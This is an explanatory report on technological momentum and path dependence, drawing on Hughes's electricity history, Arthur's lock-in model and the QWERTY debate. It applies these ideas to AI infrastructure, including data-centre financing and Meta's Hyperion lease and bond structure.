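# Technological momentum and path dependence in AI infrastructure and paradigms

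## What technological momentum and path dependence mean

Technological momentum is the tendency of a mature technical system to keep developing in the same direction because of the capital, organisations and interests tied to it. The American historian Thomas P. Hughes introduced the term in 1969 and revised the concept until 1994, drawing mostly on the history of electric power. Path dependence, a concept from economics, means that the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. Both concepts are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where many of the basic technical choices are only a few years old but already have large organisations and a great deal of money behind them.

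Hughes was answering an old question: does technology shape society, or does society shape technology?

Technological determinism is the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gives the historian Lynn White's account of medieval farming as a sophisticated example. In White's account, the heavy, wet soils of northern Europe called for a wheeled plough that could turn the earth over, and pulling it took eight oxen. Few peasants owned eight, so they pooled their animals, combined their land into large open fields and let a village council decide when to plant. The medieval manor grew out of this arrangement. Karl Marx had expressed the general idea more bluntly when he wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", a line that Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*,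 treats as the start of the modern debate. People also talk about AI in this way. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as an independent force acting on Americans, though it otherwise treats his comments as sensible.

Social constructivists observe that engineers usually have several workable designs to choose from, and they explain which design wins by the social groups that contended over it. Their standard case is the bicycle in the late nineteenth century, when sporting cyclists, touring cyclists, women and elderly men all posed different problems and manufacturers built different machines for them. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker found no single best bicycle in this history; the designs that survived reflected the relative strength of the groups.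 Professional habit can influence the choice of design in the same way as consumer taste. Hughes recounts that when the Manhattan Project needed a way to cool its plutonium reactors, engineers at DuPont favoured gas, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth, and another physicist, Eugene Wigner, recommended water, which the project eventually adopted.

Hughes's own evidence from electricity also counts against determinism. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago drew its power from a few large turbine stations working as a single system. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations, 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies, and its electricity was expensive. The two cities had different laws, although the physics was the same and some of the equipment came from the same American and German designers. Starting in 1882, Parliament had passed a series of acts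 that kept electricity supply within the old parish and county boundaries, because a local government could neither regulate nor buy a system that extended beyond its borders.

Constructivism, though, is better at explaining a technology's early years than what happens once it is built and a city depends on it. Hughes argued that society mostly shapes a technological system while it is young, and that the system mostly shapes society once it matures. His main example in the 1994 essay "Technological Momentum" was EBASCO, an American holding company for electric utilities in the 1920s. As Shields (2007) summarises the argument in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, EBASCO began by adapting to its surroundings, but as it grew they increasingly adapted to it, until only an event on the scale of the Great Depression could change its course.

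### Hughes's vocabulary

Most of Hughes's terms come from *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification between 1880 and 1930.

System builders assemble machines, firms, laws and finance into a working whole. Samuel Insull is a clear example, because his technical, legal and financial moves each made the next one possible. *The System Must Be First* (Hughes, 1989) describes how Insull, once Thomas Edison's personal secretary, took over a small Chicago utility in 1892 and absorbed about twenty others within three decades. He replaced reciprocating steam engines with turbines, which were so much more powerful that one station had to serve a far larger area. He therefore used political influence in the city to widen the company's franchise, then called for state rather than city regulation so that the network could spread further. A reputation for good management let the company borrow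 at lower interest, which made its electricity cheaper.

A reverse salient is a component that lags behind the rest of a system and holds back its growth. In a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes said he took the image from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, in which one bulge in the line absorbed the effort of a whole army. He preferred it to "bottleneck", which he thought too rigid for a front that advances unevenly. Edison's reverse salient was the filament, because the rest of the lighting system could not develop until the bulb had one that lasted. Progress in one part of a system often makes another part lag. The gyrocompass corrected one such lag. Iron hulls and electric motors had improved ships but disturbed their magnetic compasses, just when longer-range guns had made an accurate heading more important.

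Load factor is the average load on a system divided by its peak load. It mattered to Insull because nobody could store electricity economically. A utility had to own enough generators to meet peak demand, on a dark December afternoon for example, and it paid interest on all of them even when demand fell at night. If each kilowatt of capacity costs K a year in interest and other fixed charges, and capacity equals the peak, then the capital cost of one kilowatt-hour is K / (8,760 × load factor), where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. If K is $100, for example, the capital cost per kilowatt-hour is 3.8 cents at a load factor of 30% and 1.9 cents at 60%. Insull therefore sought customers who would use power when demand was low, including chemical plants that ran all night, households that could be persuaded to use irons, fans and refrigerators (the company opened an "Electric Shop" in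 1909 for this purpose), and whole new districts with different daily habits. Hughes thought this search for a diverse set of customers was a major and neglected reason why large systems keep expanding, which critics tended to attribute only to greed and a drive for monopoly. The same arithmetic applies wherever capital is the main expense, and Hughes named airlines and computer networks among the later cases.

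Hughes described momentum by analogy with physics. A system has mass (its machines, structures and other physical artefacts), velocity (its rate of growth) and direction (its goals). His first example, in 1969, came from the German chemical industry. During the First World War, BASF expanded its use of the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia under high pressure. It came out of the war with plants, chemists and engineers suited to high-pressure work, and looked for a new use for them. It found one in hydrogenation, which turns coal into petrol. IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, built a works at Leuna that was producing 70,000 tons of petrol a year by late 1929 and 100,000 by 1931. Then the Depression ruined the market. In December 1933 Farben signed a contract to supply synthetic petrol to Hitler's government, and Hughes argued that it did so partly because it was determined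 to save Leuna.

Shields observes that this first account makes the company seem driven by a power it could not control. Hughes later moved away from that view. In 1983 he attributed momentum to the whole system of machines and institutions rather than to the technology alone, and in 1987 he insisted that such systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum".

### What gives a system its momentum

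By the 1920s the electrical industry had every source of momentum that Hughes identified:

- Fixed capital. Power stations, cables and specialised factories last a long time and are of little use for anything else.
- Trained people. The United States had 45,000 engineers in 1900 and 230,000 in 1930. By 1928 courses in electrical engineering, a subject with no university departments of its own before 1880, enrolled half as many students again as the older civil and mechanical courses. Employers hired professors as consultants and gave laboratories their equipment, so the next cohort learned the problems that the existing industry wanted solved.
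- Firms. The inventor Elmer Sperry rarely met a manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had sunk skill and money, and several times had to found a company in order to get an invention made. Established firms do invent, but mostly what Hughes called conservative inventions, which correct faults in the system they already run.
- Regulators, whose powers and boundaries come to fit the system they oversee. Insull wanted regulation at the level of the state because it suited a large network. London's local authorities defended parish boundaries because those suited small ones.
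- Vested interests. Insull's companies held nearly $3 billion of property in the mid-1920s, with some 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders.

Hughes thought the mass of a system comes especially from "the organizations and people committed by various interests" to it (quoted in Zachary, 2014, *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes*). If he was right, a system can continue in the same direction even as its machines wear out and their owners replace them.

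In his 1994 essay, Hughes illustrated technological momentum with examples but declined to define it formally, and there is no unit for comparing the momentum of two systems. A reviewer of *Does Technology Drive History?*, the book in which the essay appeared, objected that Hughes often described inertia, meaning an inability to change, but chose a word that implies movement. The objection is fair because fast growth and difficulty in changing direction are separate properties. An old railway network, for example, may be shrinking and still be very hard to replace. The metaphor best fits a system that has both properties, as American electricity supply did in the 1920s and as AI does now.

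### How path dependence differs

Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines the term, as economists use it, to mean that outcomes depend on the path of previous outcomes and not simply on current conditions. Choices made for temporary reasons can persist long after those reasons have gone. A process is path dependent if changing only the order of some early events, under the same starting conditions, can lead it to settle in a different place. Such a process may end in lock-in, where adopters keep choosing an option because leaving it would cost each of them more than they would gain.

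Many writers do not distinguish momentum from path dependence or lock-in. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, note that what Hughes called momentum is elsewhere called "path dependence" or "lock-in", and Zachary treats the QWERTY keyboard as an example of momentum. The distinction is useful because path dependence concerns how chance and early choices select one course from several, while momentum is a property of a system that is already large, whatever put it on its course.

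The history of electricity shows why it is useful to distinguish momentum from path dependence. Edison built his business on direct current, but the industry later adopted alternating current. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, an essay on *Networks of Power*, argues that direct current could have won with suitable breakthroughs, which would make the outcome path dependent. That is open to doubt, since low-voltage direct current was expensive to send over any distance and alternating current dealt with that problem. The momentum of the grid that followed doesn't depend on who is right. Its power stations, engineers and bondholders would have been just as hard to shift if alternating current had been the best choice from the start.

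A system can have path dependence or momentum without the other. A keyboard layout may survive because of an early lead, even though no power stations, regulators or bondholders support it. Britain started with the most fragmented electricity supply of any major industrial country, but in the 1920s its government was planning a national grid and asking Insull to preside over it. Two very different starting points led towards large interconnected networks, which suggests that the broad form of the grid did not depend much on the order of early events, however much momentum it had once it existed.

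The philosopher Andrew Feenberg uses a stricter sense of path dependence in the essay *Momentum*, in which people cannot reverse a choice because it has changed their surroundings. Americans who adopted the private car built distant suburbs and dismantled their trolley lines, and the dense cities that public transport had served well no longer exist. This is an extreme case. Many path-dependent outcomes can be reversed with enough money and effort, and people usually disagree about how much it would take.

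Evidence of path dependence gives some reason to suspect that a neglected alternative was at least as good as the winner. Evidence of momentum shows only that changing course will be difficult, which can be true even when the present course is the right one.

### The five layers of today's AI system

A large technical system is a network of equipment, firms, rules and skills that work together. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) described AI as an emerging system of this kind. AI's central product today is the language model. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Developers train it to predict what comes next in vast quantities of text, then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Making and running language models involves five layers.

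Data centres and their power supply form the bottom layer of AI infrastructure. Data centres are buildings full of computers, with cooling plant, grid connections and long-term financing. Most of the largest belong to hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They use this capacity for their own products and rent it to other AI developers.

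The buildings contain accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Chips and software form a single layer because an accelerator is useless without software that turns a researcher's program into instructions for the chip. Developers first wrote most AI software for one such platform, Nvidia's CUDA.

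The third layer is model architecture, the mathematical plan of the neural network. Most leading language models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017.

The next layer up is the interface, which for the public is usually a chat window where a person types a message and the model replies. Programmers' software follows the same pattern, generally sending requests to a model as a list of messages.

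The last layer consists of organisations: the companies that develop models, their investors and suppliers, the university departments that train their staff, the customers who have rebuilt their work around the products, and the public agencies that promote or regulate the industry.

The layers depend on one another, as the parts of Sperry's ships did. Engineers design data centres around the heat and power draw of particular chips, and chip designers plan for the models they expect customers to run. A change that looks easy in one layer may therefore require difficult changes in the next.

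Momentum has no unit of measurement, so this report compares the layers roughly, by asking three questions about each. The first is what it would cost to switch to something else. The answer should cover only what the switch would require from now on, including forgone income and skills that must be relearned. It should exclude sunk costs, which are money the owner has already spent and cannot recover by stopping.

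A change can be worth making for a society as a whole and still fail because the people who would lose from it are not the ones who would benefit. In London, customers paid high prices for electricity because the system was fragmented, and engineers complained loudly about the medieval boundaries that divided it. But abandoning those boundaries would have taken authority away from local governments, and Parliament protected them for years.

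How easily a choice can be changed also depends on how often it comes up again. A household that dislikes its light bulbs can buy a different kind when they burn out, but it never has occasion to choose its mains voltage, even though it has no particular stake in the number. An expensive piece of equipment that its owner has to replace every few years may therefore be easier to change than a convention that costs almost nothing but that nobody has occasion to reconsider.

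## How an early lead becomes lock-in

Economists have long known that some markets favour whoever gets ahead. Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that if several competing firms all became more efficient as they grew, the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he could not say which firm that would be. In the early 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur got around this problem by treating market growth as partly a matter of chance. He recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected his paper on the idea over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

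### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined a large population whose members all own an outmoded machine. Each keeps it until it fails, then chooses technology A or technology B and holds on to that choice for good. Half the population are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. Their payoffs also depend on how many people have already adopted each technology, nA and nB:

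| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Because of the natural preferences, aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. r and s measure how much each earlier adoption adds to the payoff. When they are positive, the model has increasing returns to adoption, meaning an option becomes more valuable or cheaper as more people use it.

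An S-type abandons B when aS + s·nA exceeds bS + s·nB. Rearranged, this is the condition

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s.

By the same steps, an R-type abandons A when

nB − nA > (aR − bR) / r.

In both cases the critical lead is the strength of the natural preference divided by the strength of the increasing returns.

The observer in Arthur's model knows everything except the order in which people arrive. That order depends on what Arthur calls "historical small events", such as whose old machine breaks down first. While neither technology is far ahead, R-types choose A and S-types choose B, so the difference nA − nB follows a random walk, going up or down by one with each arrival as if by coin toss. Once A's lead passes the critical value, S-types choose A as well, and every later adoption adds to the lead. The critical value is therefore an absorbing barrier, meaning that a walk that reaches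 it never comes back. B has its own barrier on the other side.

In Puffert's numerical version, each adopter's preferred technology starts with a payoff of 10 and the alternative with 8, and each technology's payoff rises by 0.1 with every adoption. A lead of more than 20 adoptions therefore outweighs the initial preference. If the lead follows a fair random walk from zero, it takes 21² = 441 adoptions on average for either technology to get 21 ahead. If it took exactly 441, the leader would have 231 users and the other technology 210, a split of 52% to 48%, and all later adopters would choose the leader.

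Small advantages before that point change the odds without deciding the matter. The chance that A wins equals the current distance to B's barrier divided by the distance between the two barriers. At the start this is 21/42, or one half. If A happens to get 10 ahead, it becomes 31/42, or 74%. The barriers need not be symmetrical either. Ignoring the rounding to whole adopters, A's chance at the start is

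s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)].

If R-types cared twice as much about getting A as S-types cared about getting B, A would win only about two times in three.

With constant or diminishing returns, the market ends up evenly split regardless of the order in which adopters arrive. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns, because builders use the best dam sites first and each new dam costs more. In the model, diminishing returns make r and s negative, so when one technology gets too far ahead, new adopters choose the other and the lead shrinks. With constant returns, the lead changes at random, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adopters, so it shrinks as a share of the market.

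### What follows from the model

Arthur drew attention to four properties of competition under increasing returns. The outcome is unpredictable: an observer who knows every preference and every payoff can say that one technology will take the market, but not which. It also depends on small events, which is what makes the process path dependent. (Arthur's technical word for this is "non-ergodic".)

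Lock-in may also be inefficient, even if every adopter chooses sensibly. In his 1989 article, Arthur used a simpler example in which everyone has the same tastes and chooses between two technologies, A and B. The payoff from A starts at 10 and rises by 1 after every ten adoptions. The payoff from B starts at only 4 but rises by 3 after every ten. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to later adopters, so everyone chooses A. A hundred adopters would receive a total of 1,450 from A, but they would have received 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

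The fourth property, inflexibility, means that small subsidies or taxes no longer work once a technology has locked in. In the two-type example, when A is ahead, an S-type gets 0.1 × lead − 2 more from A than from B, and a subsidy on B has to exceed this to win the S-type back. That amount is 8 when the lead is 100, and 98 when it is 1,000. Even then the subsidy only stops the lead from growing on average, because R-types still choose A and each new adopter is again equally likely to choose either technology. To shrink the lead, a government would have to win over the R-types as well, which takes a subsidy of more than 0.1 × lead + 2 each. Paying every adopter just over that amount until the lead fell to zero would cost about 705 in all from a lead of 100, and about 52,000 from a lead of 1,000.

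A much smaller subsidy can matter at the start. A standing subsidy of 1 on B, offered from the first adoption, moves both barriers by 10 and raises B's chance of winning from 50% to 74%. If A already leads by 100, the same subsidy changes nobody's choice. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process early, but he noted that a new technology's eventual returns are hard to predict, so an early subsidy may go to the wrong technology.

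These results depend on returns continuing to rise. Arthur acknowledged that two technologies can share a market indefinitely if the benefits of experience run out and payoffs level off.

### Where increasing returns come from

Scale is the most familiar source. A railway's cost per ton-mile falls as freight increases, because the cost of the track is spread over more traffic. Arthur suggested that a well-timed lobbying campaign or a new industrial region could therefore tip one country towards rail and another towards road. Learning has a similar effect, because engineers improve a design by using it, as they did with supersonic aircraft once some had flown. Puffert reports the economist Robin Cowan's argument that this is how the light-water design came to dominate civilian nuclear power. The design came from submarines, and governments rushed it into use during the Cold War. After that,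 it was the one engineers knew best.

Network effects work on the buyer's side. A video recorder is worth more if many other people own the same format, because rental shops then stock more films for it. Coordination is a closely related source of lock-in, in which a choice works only if the neighbours make it too. For example, farmers cannot control pests with predatory insects if chemical sprays drift over from the next field. Where adopters care about what others will do later, expectations alone can be enough, because buyers may choose a system they think will win and so make it win.

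How hard a lead is to overcome depends partly on its source. A rival with enough money can match the leader's scale by building a large factory, but experience takes time to acquire, even if the rival can hire some of the leader's engineers. Expectations can reverse quickly if a credible competitor appears. A network of existing users is harder to copy, though a newcomer may be able to connect to it.

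### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known case of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars carrying the letters struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see, so if one jammed, the machine kept printing the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to make the bars jam less often, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873.

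QWERTY's early lead was small. By the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival typewriters without typebars had no jamming problem to solve. Some of these rivals used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

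David attributes the lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which its teachers first adapted to Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Because retraining a typist was expensive and fitting a different keyboard to a new typewriter was becoming cheap, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David also claimed that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

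The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in a 1990 article, *The Fable of the Keys*. Puffert reports that they showed the experiments behind the dramatic claims for Dvorak were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman has estimated about 10%. Either figure gives little reason to retrain the world's typists. Their argument was weaker against David's account of how QWERTY first won. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that manufacturers could have taught typing on other keyboards themselves, but gave no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered.

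Historians still disagree about the origin of the QWERTY layout. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attribute it to creative design and deliberate competitive strategy. Even if this is right and the popular story of an accident is wrong, the layout's persistence would still be path dependent. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that the people who start such a process usually act deliberately and for profit but do not foresee the larger system that others will build around their choice, just as Remington's engineers did not foresee touch-typing manuals.

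In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, extended the attack to the theory itself. They divided path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when two formats are equally good and one becomes standard.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when making it.
- Third-degree: people end up with an inferior option although they knew, or could have known, of a better one and had a feasible way to reach it.

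They accepted that the milder forms are common but argued that only the third form would be evidence of market failure. They knew of no convincing example of that form.

Their main theoretical point is that a better technology often has an owner. In Arthur's example with uniform tastes, the owner of B could pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, for a total of 90. B would then match A's starting payoff and create 300 more value than A over a hundred adoptions, some of which the owner could recover through higher prices. This is a good answer to the example as Arthur set it out, provided that the owner knows how B's payoffs will rise, because without that knowledge nobody has a reason to pay early adopters.

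The history of video recorders shows that an early lead does not always become lock-in. Sony's Betamax went on sale in April 1975 and had the American home market almost to itself for two years. RCA then began selling machines in the rival VHS format that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to VHS. Positive feedback helped VHS once it was ahead, since Puffert reports that suppliers and distributors backed it partly because they saw others doing so. Tests found no consistent advantage in Betamax's picture.

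Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes a laboratory study in which participants played sixty rounds of competition between platforms and never got stuck on the inferior one, even when it had a substantial head start. This is evidence that people can coordinate on a better option, but it is weaker evidence about technologies whose merits become clear only after years of investment.

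David replied in 2000 that the three degrees classify outcomes, while path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. He also thought that no case could meet the definition of the third degree, because if everyone would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have made it. He used "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered a state, good or bad, that it will not leave without some outside force. The cost of escaping is partly a result of the path taken, so a high cost today does not show that the original choice was harmless.

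Britain's coal wagons are a harder case for the critics than QWERTY. Thorstein Veblen mocked their small size as early as 1915. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger wagons, owned and controlled by the railways, would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% on the investment. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons. Regulation obliged the railways either to carry them or to compensate their owners, and a railway would save little until most of the old wagons had gone. The small wagons survived until the state nationalised coal and the railways after the Second World War. Liebowitz and Margolis could still ask whether the savings would have covered the cost of changing the law earlier, which Scott did not estimate. Even so, a large, visible inefficiency lasted for decades while the people involved acted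 rationally.

A technology's dominance is poor evidence that it was either better or worse than its rivals. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical summary, still states that the market locked in an inferior technology with both QWERTY and VHS, although the evidence is weak for QWERTY and weaker for VHS. Nor does winning show that a technology was the best, since its later superiority may come from the investment that winning attracted. Arthur thought that steam cars might have matched petrol ones with equal development. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that nobody can test such a claim, because it concerns research that never took place. The same difficulty affects any judgement about whether the transformer won on merit.

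### How lock-in ends

Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-in*, an analysis of economies built around fossil fuels, describes lock-in as persistent but not permanent. Outside the model, several things can end it.

A gateway technology is a converter or adapter that lets two incompatible systems work together. The economists Paul David and Julie Bunn developed the idea in a 1988 article on electricity supply. Their example was the rotary converter, patented by Charles Bradley in 1887, which turned direct current into alternating current and back. It let owners of direct-current equipment connect it to an alternating-current network without scrapping it. Berg (1988), in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, summarises the surprising part of their finding, which is that the device worked equally well in both directions but helped alternating current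 win. The French version of the study, David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, connects the converter with the displacement of direct current from American power supply between 1890 and 1910.

A converter reduces the value of each unit of lead, which a subsidy cannot do. Suppose that in the worked example the increasing returns come entirely from the network of users, and that a converter gives users of each technology 90% of the benefit of the other's network. Each unit of lead is then worth 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the critical lead rises from 20 to 200. If A is 100 ahead, S-types go back to B without any subsidy, but if A is 1,000 ahead, they still choose A. A converter may therefore arrive too late or work too poorly to win them back, and it does not reduce a leader's advantage in scale or experience. Berg adds that a good converter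 reduces the incentive to agree on a common standard.

New niches are another way out of lock-in. A group of users whose needs differ enough from everyone else's will choose the minority technology even when it is far behind. In the example, someone who preferred B by 12 instead of 2 would still choose it when A led by 100. Cotton mills long used both ring and mule spinning machines because the ring was more efficient but the mule could spin a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades. Lock-in can also break when conditions change for existing users. New pests and resistance to pesticides have ended local lock-in to particular methods of pest control.

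Old equipment also wears out, which gives its owner a chance to switch, but this helps little if new parts must fit those still in use. No track or rolling stock from the earliest railways is still in use, yet more than half the world's railways have the gauge that George Stephenson took from a horse-drawn coal tramway, because each replacement had to fit the existing track or wheels. Spain has kept its different gauge despite growing trade with the rest of Europe, since conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

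### Two assumptions that AI breaks

Adopters in Arthur's model choose only once, so a lead can grow without limit, but buyers of AI chips replace them every few years. If each machine in the worked example lasted only until 100 more people had bought one, and payoffs depended on the machines still in use, A's lead could never exceed 100. The subsidy needed to win over an S-type would never rise above 8, or above 12 for an R-type, however long A had dominated. This limit applies only to advantages that disappear with the equipment. Software written for a chip, and the skills of the people who write it, can outlast many generations of hardware, as the railway gauge did.

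Arthur also assumed that nobody owns the competing technologies or can manipulate their price, and he explicitly excluded patented techniques and trade secrets. This assumption reasonably describes the transformer, a published design that any developer can use, but not Nvidia's CUDA or Google's TPUs. The owner of a promising alternative can sell below cost, pay customers to switch or fund a converter, which makes a lead easier to overturn than Arthur's model suggests. But the owner of the dominant technology can also cut prices, and it can use profits from its existing customers to fund the cuts.

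## Data centres, power and debt

Data centres are the layer of the AI system most like the electricity networks Hughes studied, and their owners increasingly borrow to build them. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution conference paper, estimates the cost of the American build-out by pricing one typical site and scaling up.

The site is a campus that trains AI models and draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households use. The building costs about $2.2 billion, extra power infrastructure such as substations and grid connections about $0.4 billion, and the computing equipment about $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion for 0.2 gigawatts (GW), or $41 billion per GW. Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to finish 183 GW in the United States by 2032 and another 118 GW later. At that rate, the first 183 GW would cost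 about $7.5 trillion. Early spending on the later projects brings total investment over 2025–2032 to about $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year.

The estimate depends on the list of projects behind it. In a draft from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh assumed 200 GW and reached $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP, so the total rose by a quarter in six months. Developers also announce many sites that they have not begun to build. A market commentary by FXStreet (2026) counted 148 GW announced over two and a half years, of which about 12 GW was running and 20.6 GW was under construction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, or about 2% of GDP. Other builders add to that, but annual investment would still have to rise considerably to reach the forecast average of 3.6%.

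If it did, the build-out would be larger relative to the economy than any of the earlier American booms in Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison, including canals:

| Boom | Years | Average investment per year, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4 |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1 |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6 |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8 |
| AI data centres (forecast) | 2025–2032 | 3.6 |

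The comparison overstates AI's resemblance to the railways, because about two-thirds of AI spending goes to computing equipment that lasts a few years. Spending on buildings and power infrastructure alone would average about 1.15% of GDP a year, close to the figure for electrification and less than half the figure for railways.

### How spending becomes momentum

The five largest hyperscalers, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. West (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that four of the five spent $130.65 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier.

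Sunk costs affect an owner's next decision only indirectly, by leaving the owner with a building and machines that are cheap to run compared with what they cost to buy. Contracts affect that decision more directly because they commit the owner to future payments.

By late October 2026 the same five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count described in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this was for leases that had not started, some of them lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion was for other orders. Alphabet alone had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total is only a rough guide to data-centre spending, because each company reports its commitments differently and some of the money is for other things, such as Meta's consumer hardware.

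A company can stop signing new contracts more easily than it can get out of existing ones. In a quarterly filing, Meta (2026) listed $237.67 billion of non-cancellable contractual commitments as of March, only 38% of which falls due before the end of 2027. Meta had also promised to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years if the provider could not sell it to anyone else. Its leases that had yet to start grew from $182.88 billion in March to $347 billion by June, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis.

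Borrowing adds pressure to keep chips busy because interest is a fixed cost, and a higher load factor spreads fixed costs over more output, as it did with Insull's generators. An owner with interest to pay will therefore look for more customers or cut prices before it considers closing.

### Who owes what in the Hyperion deal

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, combines these obligations. Meta (2025) announced in October 2025 that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, own 80% of the joint venture developing the campus, and Meta owns 20%. The budget of about $27 billion covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure, but Meta has to pay for the chips itself. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed the land and the partly completed construction, and received about $3 billion from the venture.

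The venture then borrowed $27 billion by selling bonds that mature in 2049. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune (2025). The main obligations run as follows:

| Who owes | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | The venture | About $12.3 billion in rent under the initial four-year leases, which start in 2029 |
| Meta | The venture | If it leaves during the first 16 years, any shortfall between the campus's value and a guaranteed minimum, which starts at about $28 billion and declines |
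| Blue Owl's funds and Meta | The venture | 80% and 20% of the development costs |
| The venture | Bondholders | Interest at 6.58%, or about $1.8 billion a year at first, and repayment of the $27 billion |

The lease runs for four years. The property news service Bisnow notes that such leases typically run for at least ten, and that Meta wanted flexibility because it was unsure how much computing it would need for training. Lenders wanted 20 years of dependable income, and the guarantee reconciles the two demands. Meta may renew up to a total of 20 years or leave at each renewal date, but if it leaves and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference.

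The deal lets Meta leave cheaply if only its own plans change, but leaving could be expensive if the whole industry cuts back at once. Suppose the guaranteed minimum has fallen to $24 billion. If Meta leaves for a site it prefers while demand for data centres is strong, a buyer may well pay more than $24 billion for the campus, and Meta would owe nothing. If it leaves because demand for AI has collapsed, the campus might sell for only $10 billion, and Meta would owe the other $14 billion.

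Meta considers a payment under the guarantee improbable and has recorded no liability for it. Its filing puts its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion, including the first leases, the guarantee and its own investment. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, listed the judgement that keeps the venture off Meta's balance sheet as a key audit matter, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). The investment blog findvalue23 says in *Study* that Meta must pay rent even if construction is late, in return for later credits, and must cover any costs above 105% of the budget. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the arrangement costs at least one percentage point more in interest than ordinary Meta bonds would, or over $5 billion during the life of the debt. In exchange, Meta keeps the debt off its books, which protects its credit rating and share price.

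Other projects now use the same structure. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* describes a venture in El Paso in which BlackRock's funds hold 80%, Meta leases the campus for four years with four options to extend, and a guarantee of about $13 billion supports $12.5 billion of debt.

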